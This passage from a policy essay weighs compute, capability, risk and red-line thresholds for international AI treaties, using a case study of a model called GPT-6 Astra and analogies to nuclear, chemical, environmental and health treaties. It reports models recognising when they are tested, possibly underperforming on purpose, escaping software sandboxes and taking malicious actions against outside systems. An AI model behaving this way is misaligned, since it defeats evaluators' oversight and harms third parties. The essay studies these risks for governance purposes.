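Governments could base oversight on what a model can do, or on how likely it is to cause harm, instead of on the number of operations used to train it. Compute would then serve at most as a first filter for choosing which models to test. The Call for Control proposed a similar approach, in which states would meet once models cross capability thresholds. Capability and risk are closer to what people fear than an operation count is. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and so far the companies that build the models have done most of the testing.

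### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds, red lines and incidents

People often use these four terms as if they were interchangeable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, can illustrate all of them.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty. For example, OpenAI rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026), and under the company's rules a model at that level needs strong safeguards before release. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also includes safeguards in the definition, so that a threshold depends on a model's abilities together with adequate measures against misuse, but it warns that not everyone uses the term this way.

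A red line is an ability that no model may have, however good its safeguards. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. If Sol can do that, it has crossed the line even if OpenAI blocks every such request.

A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might require that Sol have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a cyberattack that costs over $10 billion. Sol could be above this threshold if anyone could download it and below it if only vetted customers had access.

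ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind July's attack on Hugging Face. An incident like this has already happened, so it requires no forecast and is hard to dispute. That probably explains why the United States and China could agree on a channel for incidents and nothing more. But an incident gives other states a claim only after the damage is done.

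### A risk threshold with numbers

In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the four, because it measures the thing governments want to limit. Suppose a treaty requires notification of any training run whose expected death toll exceeds 100, where:

expected deaths = probability of a disaster × deaths if it happens

A developer plans a model that might help someone release a pathogen, and everyone agrees that such an attack would kill 10 million people. The developer's assessors put the probability at 1 in 1 million, which gives 10 expected deaths, a tenth of the threshold. A neighbouring government's assessors put it at 1 in 10,000, which gives 1,000 expected deaths, ten times the threshold. A disagreement by a factor of 100 is not unusual for an event that has never happened, and it doesn't mean that either side has made a mistake.

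A treaty body that found both estimates equally plausible could average the two probabilities, get about 1 in 20,000, or 505 expected deaths, and require notification. If it instead took the geometric mean, a common way to combine estimates of very different sizes, it would get 1 in 100,000 and exactly 100 expected deaths. Whether notification was required would therefore depend on the treaty's rule for averaging estimates.

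The ordinary average is the right one for expected deaths, and it depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the body gave the neighbour's assessors just a 1 in 11 chance of being right, the expected toll would reach 100. A risk threshold would therefore cover many runs that their developers sincerely believe are safe if it were applied honestly, but almost none if the developer alone applied it.

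### What the experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues, from Oxford, the OECD's AI policy unit and the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed experts on all these thresholds in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants came from universities, governments, companies and civil society in roughly equal numbers, but nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

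Respondents most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and internationally harmonised (1.14). They opposed letting companies alone choose the thresholds (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments alone choose them (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08).

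Respondents agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They were evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release (0.00), but strongly supported further scrutiny in that case (1.49). Support for pausing development averaged 0.50 for capability thresholds in general, 0.83 where the developer cannot put adequate safeguards in place, and 1.27 where a model has crossed a red line.

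Schuett and colleagues asked respondents about notifying a company's board, its government, an independent public body and the general public, but not about notifying other governments. Publication had moderate support (0.81) and would also reach foreign governments. Respondents from companies supported notifying a public body about a capability threshold much less than the others did (0.5 against 1.33).

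The survey predates the incidents of 2026. Its authors also acknowledge that asking so many questions about how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The survey is decent evidence of which designs experts prefer, but it gives little reason to think governments would accept any of them.

### What followed the Seoul summit

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement at an AI summit in Seoul. China did not sign. The ministers agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They gave two examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

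The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but the declarations of that autumn did not set any either.

Companies moved faster, since they needed nobody else's agreement. Sixteen promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators then built on the companies' work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. So far, then, governments have required companies to have thresholds but let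 them choose the levels.

### The levels in company frameworks

Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds. These thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eight frameworks also set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical level is therefore the better template for an international rule on training.

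The frameworks differ more than they appear to. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level means that a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's corresponding level means significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in the version of its framework that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers. Anthropic has since rewritten that version. Google DeepMind compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which might exclude a model that only matches what competitors already offer.

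The choice of baseline affects whether later models cross the threshold. A dangerous ability still counts as dangerous, however many models acquire it, if companies measure each model against the tools of 2021. If they use the best tools on the market instead, each new model may add so little to the one before that none crosses the threshold, even though together the models make an attack much easier. States would need to agree on a fixed baseline before they could compare two companies' ratings.

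### GPT-6 Astra as a test

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the rating is for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

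On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities, after deciding that its safeguards were sufficient.

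A treaty that copied OpenAI's definition and required notice to other states would have given them two days before the release if confirmation triggered the duty, or 27 days if "cannot rule out" was enough. Either way, the notice would have come too late for them to influence the start of training. A lower trigger would have worked much better: OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so requiring developers to report on their next models once one had reached High would have given other governments about seven months. Only this version would have left time for the six-month response period in the International Law Commission's articles.

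In every version, the states would have had to rely on OpenAI's own rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had determined the rating itself, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how in-house experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and let it work without advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it broke out of the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

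The card reports one outside assessment of Astra's offensive cyber abilities, by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

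These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the targets differed, but they leave room to argue about the word "many". A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have pointed to Irregular's findings and said that one browser and one operating system were not many systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of its own rule. A treaty could not rely on every developer to do that, so it would need someone with authority to interpret the definition.

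The case also shows that a capability threshold and a red line can lead to very different decisions. OpenAI could release Astra under a capability threshold once it had strong enough safeguards, but it probably should not have built the model at all under the scientists' red line on autonomous cyberattacks.

### Measuring before it is too late

By the time OpenAI recognized the danger from its evaluations in August, Astra was already good at breaking into computers. Someone could have stolen its weights. With those abilities, it could also have escaped during the rest of its training. OpenAI took that risk seriously enough to pause some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that has paid for most of a run also has a strong reason to finish it.

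One answer is to forecast a model's abilities before the run. Scaling laws help little, because they predict individual abilities poorly. Extrapolating from the previous model is also unreliable, as the step from Sol to Astra suggests. On Irregular's challenges, the number of successes rose by a factor of two and a half. On an OpenAI test of escaping from restricted software environments, the success rate rose from one in 22 to ten in 22. A forecaster who expected the escape test to show the same improvement as Irregular's challenges would have badly underestimated the result.

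Forecasts may still be good enough for notification, where a false alarm does little harm. A treaty could presume that any larger successor to a High model will reach at least that level and might reach the next, and let the developer argue otherwise. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues only weakly supported evaluating models before training (0.46), but this presumption requires no evaluation.

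Another answer is to test checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Experts supported testing at regular intervals, for example after each set increase in compute (1.41), and gave weaker support to testing during training as such (0.83). A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month. If testers examine the model each time the compute doubles, they might test it on about days 4, 7 and 15. Half of the compute would remain after the day 15 test, so they would probably want more frequent tests near the end.

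Testing also takes time. Astra needed 41 hours to get through the official version of the browser, and in that time this run would complete another 6% of its operations. The developer can either leave 100,000 expensive chips idle or accept that the result describes a slightly older model. The second option seems reasonable if the alarm level is well below the threshold.

Tests on a checkpoint can understate what the finished model will be able to do, and it is hard to say by how much. A checkpoint from before post-training often performs poorly at long tasks because it has not yet learned to act as an agent, and a few weeks of reinforcement learning may bring out abilities that the test missed. Even for a finished model, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound of what a model can do, since better prompts or further training could reveal more. Checkpoint tests are therefore much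 better at showing that a run has become dangerous than at showing that it is still safe.

OpenAI already does something similar. After the July attack and the warning about Astra, it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. An international version would need outsiders to see the results and perhaps handle the checkpoints, which are a prime target for theft.

### Pacing by capability

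A government could also control how quickly capabilities advance, instead of predicting what each run will produce. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They wrote the proposals in "the better part of a week" and designed them for American law, but consider them promising for international use too.

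The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers.

The second option is to let companies resume training with a small share of their compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. This would discourage them from using it to gain an advantage, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would tighten or relax the percentages according to a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lifland and colleagues would add private benchmarks to make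 the index harder to game.

An index is useful for tracking overall progress, but it would be a poor trigger for action on a particular danger. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of building software exploits, though OpenAI suspects its training data included some of the flaws tested. It did slightly worse than Sol on a test of designing DNA sequences. An index averages such results, so a model could become dangerous in one field without raising the index much.

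As an alternative to the second option, Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting which models companies may use to automate their own AI research. Their best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Astra finished training in August 2026, it could not help build its successors until May 2027. This rule avoids the measurement problem almost entirely, since an auditor needs only a date and a record of how the company uses its models. It would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, but would do little about a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

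Once the institutions exist, Lifland and colleagues would prefer independent assessors to enforce a maximum level of risk. They give the example of limiting companies to 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at this limit would accumulate a risk of about 11% in a year. If the limit applied separately to five companies with independent risks, the total would be about 45%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a limit would presumably fall as assessors improved, but few governments outside the United States would regard it as protection. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

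All four options depend on auditors having deep access to a company, and a national government can demand that access much more easily than a foreign government can. The options also assume that the developer is commercial. The defence ministry has no outside customers, so a rule that 70% of its compute must serve them makes no sense.

### Models that recognise tests

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it, and frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's more realistic simulation of everyday coding work, the figure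 was 9.6% for Astra, up from 2.8% for Sol.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a much worse problem for tests of how it behaves than for tests of what it can do. A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, but it can't fake a working attack on a browser. A high score on an ability test therefore remains good evidence of ability, and Astra's Critical rating doesn't depend on whether the model knew it was being tested.

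A low score may not show that a model lacks a capability, because the model might have refused to answer or performed badly on purpose. Testers can check for the effect of refusals by testing a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. OpenAI did this for several tests of advanced biological design, and that version scored about the same as the ordinary one. Refusals were therefore unlikely to be hiding much ability in those tests, but both versions could have underperformed deliberately. It would be sensible for an international rule to let a high score alone trigger a duty, but never to let a low score alone end one.

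### Developers who grade themselves

The surveyed experts worried about conflicts of interest more than almost anything else (1.54). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to companies (0.79) for judging whether a model exceeds a threshold.

The Astra case is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI rated its own model less favorably than it might have been able to justify, and delayed parts of its development. But a company can gain from announcing that its model is uniquely powerful, and one honest rating is weak evidence of what the next developer will do under pressure.

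Even an honest developer has to make choices that determine a test's result. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, which covers hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold for concern is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI uses this higher figure. A developer using the lower one could stay under the threshold by training its model to refuse more often, but anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

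Different testers also find different behaviour in the same model. In an OpenAI test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra made no attempt to break into systems outside its task. The UK's AI Security Institute ran other simulated cybersecurity exercises and found malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts, falling to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Neither result is wrong, but nobody would have known about the second if OpenAI had been the only tester.

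Outside testing would solve much of the problem for private developers, provided the testers get enough time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra. The problem is harder to solve for a state's own model because the government that appoints the testers also wants the model.

### States that disagree about which risks count

Governments might accept a capability trigger and still disagree about which capabilities should trigger concern. Companies already disagree about this, as Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation and OpenAI's framework does not. The Canadian company Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. The Global Call for AI Red Lines mentions engineered pandemics, but also disinformation and mass unemployment.

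Persuasion would be especially hard to include, because a government that censors its press could call almost any fluent foreign model a tool of manipulation. That would bring back disputes like the one over the culture ministry's model.

Agreement on a shorter list looks possible. The Western and Chinese scientists who met in 2024 proposed red lines on weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, and deception of developers or regulators. The scientists did not speak for their governments, but the ministers in Seoul named two similar dangers, weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

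Cyberattacks are the hardest item on the scientists' list to agree on, because the most powerful states want to be able to carry them out. The United States is also unlikely to share the classified cyber test in its order of June 2026 with China, and without it the two governments could not check that they were applying the same threshold. Hardly any government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so a treaty might begin with biology and leave cyberattacks for later. Such a treaty would have covered Astra, which can break into well-protected computers, only because OpenAI had rated the model High in biology as a precaution.

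## How existing treaties combine criteria

None of the three criteria for training runs works well alone. Governments faced a similar problem with uranium, nerve gas, power stations and epidemics, and in each case they combined several criteria.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency plans these checks around the "significant quantity", which its Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of that isotope. For uranium below 20%, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 because the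 material needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a missing significant quantity before the state could convert it.

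A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual kind, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, so a state must declare even 2 kg of plutonium. The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, determines how closely inspectors look, not whether a country's nuclear industry is an international concern. An AI treaty on this model would make states declare nearly every large computing facility, and the operation count would determine how much attention each one gets.

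The state makes the declaration, and the agency judges whether it is correct and complete, so no neighbour has to make an accusation. But the agency's access varies by state and by use. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states offer a list of facilities, and the agency can inspect only those it selects from that list. A state without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. If an AI treaty copied these exceptions, the defence ministry's secret run would probably fall outside it, and inspections in the United States and China would be largely voluntary.

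The system's worst failure involved undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared facilities. In 1993, the agency began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

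Experts also dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. He estimates that halving the IAEA's figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide the agency's significant quantities by about eight, which would lower the figure for plutonium to 1 kg. So even where the physics is well understood, the official threshold partly reflects what inspectors can afford to check.

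### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists of chemicals with quantity thresholds above which production must be declared. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The thresholds are higher for chemicals with wider commercial use.

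| Chemical | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, most other chemicals | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times the declaration threshold. A treaty on training runs could similarly require states to declare runs above 10^25 FLOP and subject those above 10^26 to inspection. It could also set lower thresholds for more dangerous models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

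Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to their own government, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check them. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a government declares the coming year's plans in advance and must report any additional activity at least five days before it starts. That timetable would suit AI developers much better than the six months in the International Law Commission's articles.

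The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, whether or not its schedules list it, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. The general rule already made this illegal, but the schedules didn't include the agent, so a laboratory making small amounts had no duty to declare them under Schedule 1. States agreed to add the Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

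Chemists had spoken publicly about Novichok agents since the early 1990s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's member states did not add them to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019. One likely reason for the delay is that would-be poisoners could learn from a public list what to make. A precise list of dangerous AI capabilities could carry the same risk, especially if it described the training methods that produce them.

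### The Espoo Convention

Many governments already accept a duty to consult their neighbours before they approve a hazardous project. The 1991 Espoo Convention applies only when a proposed activity is on the convention's list and is also likely to cause "a significant adverse transboundary" impact, according to a guide for the public from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. Some countries apply the convention to a longer list of activities.

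The list, as reproduced in Finlex (2017), Finland's database of laws, includes thermal power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts and plants that turn at least 500 tonnes of coal a day into gas or liquid. It also includes nuclear reactors of any size, except research reactors of up to 1 kilowatt. Data centres are not on the list. A gas-fired plant powering the 320,000 chips in the defence ministry's run would be covered, because generating their 300 megawatts of electricity takes roughly 600 megawatts of heat, but a neighbouring country could then ask only about the plant's air pollution, not about the model.

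When a listed project is likely to have an impact on neighbouring countries, the government must notify them no later than it informs its own public. They can comment on an environmental assessment and consult the government before it decides, but they can't veto the project. The list also lets officials quickly dismiss most projects and assess only the rest, which the general duty to prevent harm does not. A compute threshold used in the same way would only have to keep the number of assessments manageable, without establishing that a run was dangerous.

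The government planning the project first decides whether harm abroad is likely. If a neighbour disagrees and talks fail, the neighbour can take that one question to an inquiry commission of three scientific experts. Romania was the first to do so, after Ukraine began dredging a shipping canal in the Danube delta in 2004. In July 2006, when ships had been using the canal for almost two years, the experts found that significant harm in Romania was likely. In 2008, the convention's members found Ukraine in breach. An inquiry that slow would be useless for a training run that lasts a month, though a standing panel of experts might give a preliminary answer in days.

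Changing the convention has been even slower. Changes that the parties adopted in June 2004 entered into force in October 2017, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*.

### The International Health Regulations

Nearly every country is bound by the International Health Regulations of 2005, which require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about certain outbreaks and other health events. An official who hears of an unusual event answers four questions:

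1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. Any two are enough, so an event can qualify while officials still don't know what is causing it. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, the chart that officials use, also requires notification of any case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype, without going through the questions.

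Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, in the amended text published by the Council of the EU, each government assesses events on its own territory and notifies the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. A slow assessment therefore postpones the deadline. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment itself (WHO, 2023), but Article 6 contains no such limit. Under a separate annex, countries are expected to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

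Notification only reports an event, and the WHO's director-general decides whether it is an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts. Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the director-general declared an emergency in August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. According to the online encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews agreed that countries were not reliable judges of their own ability to detect and contain disease.

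Fear of the consequences may also discourage a government from reporting. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reported a dangerous training run could likewise face demands for a pause or new limits on its access to chips. An AI treaty that relies on self-reporting probably has to protect governments that report early.

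### What doesn't carry over to AI

Estimates of a significant quantity of nuclear material differ by a factor of about eight. Proposed bans on training start at compute levels that differ by a factor of a thousand, and more research may not bring them much closer. A kilogram of plutonium has the same properties whoever owns it, but 10^25 operations can produce a model that translates or one that is skilled at hacking, depending on the data and methods. There is no agreed dangerous quantity of compute, and perhaps there can't be one for models in general.

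The nuclear figures have also been stable. The physicist Edwin Lyman, quoted by Moore, traces the agency's values for enriched uranium to a 1980 glossary. Algorithmic progress could make a compute threshold wrong by a factor of ten in about two years, less time than it took to add the Novichoks to a schedule. The threshold would become meaningless over the 13 years that the Espoo amendment took. An AI treaty would therefore have to let a technical body change the thresholds without waiting for every parliament to ratify the changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure for its schedules, under which a recommended change binds all members if none objects within 90 days.

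Copying makes model weights harder to safeguard than plutonium. An inspector can discover that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store by weighing what remains, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief also does not need months of processing, since a stolen model works as soon as it is on suitable chips, and it can be copied again at almost no cost.

A virus is a better comparison in this respect, which is one reason to use the health regulations as a template. But doctors notice a spreading virus because it makes people ill, whereas a stolen model may go undetected until someone uses it. The health regulations start from an event that has already occurred, but other governments would need to hear about a dangerous model while it was still in one data centre, ideally before it existed.

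### The Strategic Foresight Group's combined test

The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, has proposed a combination of criteria for AI. Its report *The Essential Convergence* (2026) calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave most regulation to individual countries. The group's test for which models to cover appears in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A model would qualify if it both took roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP or more to train and showed capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". The rules would address only four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control.

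The main argument for the compute band is that governments are already close to it. GCSP cites South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical standard and a draft bill in the US Congress, all with reference points near 10^26. This is a fair argument about what states might accept, but the similar figures are weak evidence about danger because some drafters may have borrowed the number from one another or from Biden's 2023 executive order.

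Another reason to keep the list of risks short is political. ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation that helped host the report's launch, says the four risks are hard to contain within borders and can spread quickly through connected systems, so one country's failure could affect everyone. Governments that disagree about copyright or censorship can still agree to prevent such a failure.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, the foundation's Stauffacher (2026) gives the fullest defence of combining the two criteria. He compares frontier models to the banks whose collapse would endanger the world's financial system. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for those banks and left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators identify the banks by size and other factors, such as how closely they are connected to the rest of the system and how easily others could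 replace them. Stauffacher wants a similar mix of numbers and judgement for AI. He regards compute as a weakening proxy for capability, so he would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold on a fixed schedule. He also thinks most countries will refuse binding rules unless they get better access to AI in return.

However, the comparison with bank regulation supports a different rule from the one Stauffacher proposes. Bank regulators calculate a score for each bank and list those above a cut-off. They can also use their judgement to add a bank below the cut-off, so a small bank that everyone depends on can qualify. Stauffacher's test requires both high compute and exceptional capability, so judgement can only remove models from the list. The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is closer to the banking rules.

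The capability half of the test can't be applied until there is a model to evaluate, so a government applying the full test would learn too late that it should have told its neighbours about the run. The phrase "prior state of the art" also favours later developers, because once one company had trained a dangerous model, a rival's equally dangerous one would only match the state of the art rather than exceed it.

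The test is also not quite settled. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, told the launch meeting that countries could agree on "the compute level of 10^26-27" for deciding which models are high-risk, and he mentions no capability condition in the remarks ICT4Peace quotes. ICT4Peace's announcement, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), lists only two ultimate dangers that the safeguards are meant to prevent, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. Stauffacher's list omits manipulation and adds military harm. Agreement would be easier without manipulation on the list but much harder with military harm on it.

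It also isn't clear how a band would work as a threshold. The top of the band is ten times the bottom, so negotiators would still have to choose a number. They could treat the two ends differently, requiring a capability assessment from 10^26 and presuming danger from 10^27, but the published accounts don't include this proposal.

Most of the safeguards apply when a model is about to be released. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the strictest as a "two-key" system in which both the developer and an independent body must approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models. The group would also have importing countries set safety conditions for access to their markets. Neither measure would affect a ministry that trained a model only for its own use.

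### An illustration: four questions for a training run

The following test is invented, to show how the logic of the health regulations might work for AI. A government answers four questions about a planned run on its territory, and notifies an international body if at least two answers are yes:

1. Could the model give people a serious new ability to cause mass casualties or disable essential services?
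2. Is the run unusual, because of its size, its data or its method?
3. Is there a significant risk that the model or its effects will spread abroad?
4. Is there a significant risk that other governments will respond with restrictions or a competing run?

The government answers the questions before training begins and again whenever tests on a checkpoint give unexpected results. As with smallpox, it skips the questions in a few cases, such as any run in which an agent has broken out of its test environment.

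Suppose three developers each train a model. A state-backed firm uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to catch up with models that have been on sale elsewhere for a year, and plans to publish the weights. A US company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the successor to a model it rated High in cybersecurity. A small biotechnology firm trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of viral genomes and laboratory results, and specialists believe it could help someone make a virus more contagious. The biology run takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100s can perform in under six days.

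| | Catch-up run | Frontier run | Biology run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Serious new ability? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread abroad? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions or a race? | No | Yes | No |
| Notify under the four questions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covered by the Strategic Foresight Group's test? | No | Probably | No |

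The biology run is almost 8,000 times too small to meet the Strategic Foresight Group's test. It would just exceed the 10^22 threshold in *Article IV* of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though possible exceptions there include a presumption of approval for runs of this size. The four questions cover the biology run because no single answer, even on size, can exclude a run.

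That also makes the test harder to evade. A government that wanted to avoid disclosing the biology run would have to change two of its three yes answers to no. Under a rule that requires both high compute and high capability, it would only have to deny one of them.

Requiring any two of the four yes answers also makes officials less likely to miss a run through honest mistakes. Suppose they recognise each true yes 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would then find at least two of the biology run's three yes answers about 78% of the time. If the rule instead required two particular conditions and both were true, they would recognise both only 49% of the time. However, the any-two rule produces more false alarms. If officials wrongly answer yes to each question 10% of the time for a harmless run, it would lead to about 52 unnecessary notifications per 1,000 such runs,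 against 10 for the rule with two required conditions. These false alarms would do little harm if the rule only required a state to notify others of a run, but much more if it required the state to stop the run.

For the catch-up run, officials answer no to the first question because people can already buy models with the same abilities. If they compared the run with the tools of 2021, as OpenAI does for biology, the answer could be yes, and they would then have to give notice of the run.

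Officials can't apply even a well-designed test to a run they never hear about. Health ministries learn about outbreaks from doctors and laboratories, but nobody has to report a week's use of 64 chips. For the biology run, the best informants might be the company that rented out the chips and the supplier of the viral data, so a treaty could require both to report unusual orders. In the case of the defence ministry's run, the government would know every answer but have good reason to conceal them. The health regulations partly address this problem by allowing the WHO to act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

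## Sovereignty over territory and sovereignty over compute

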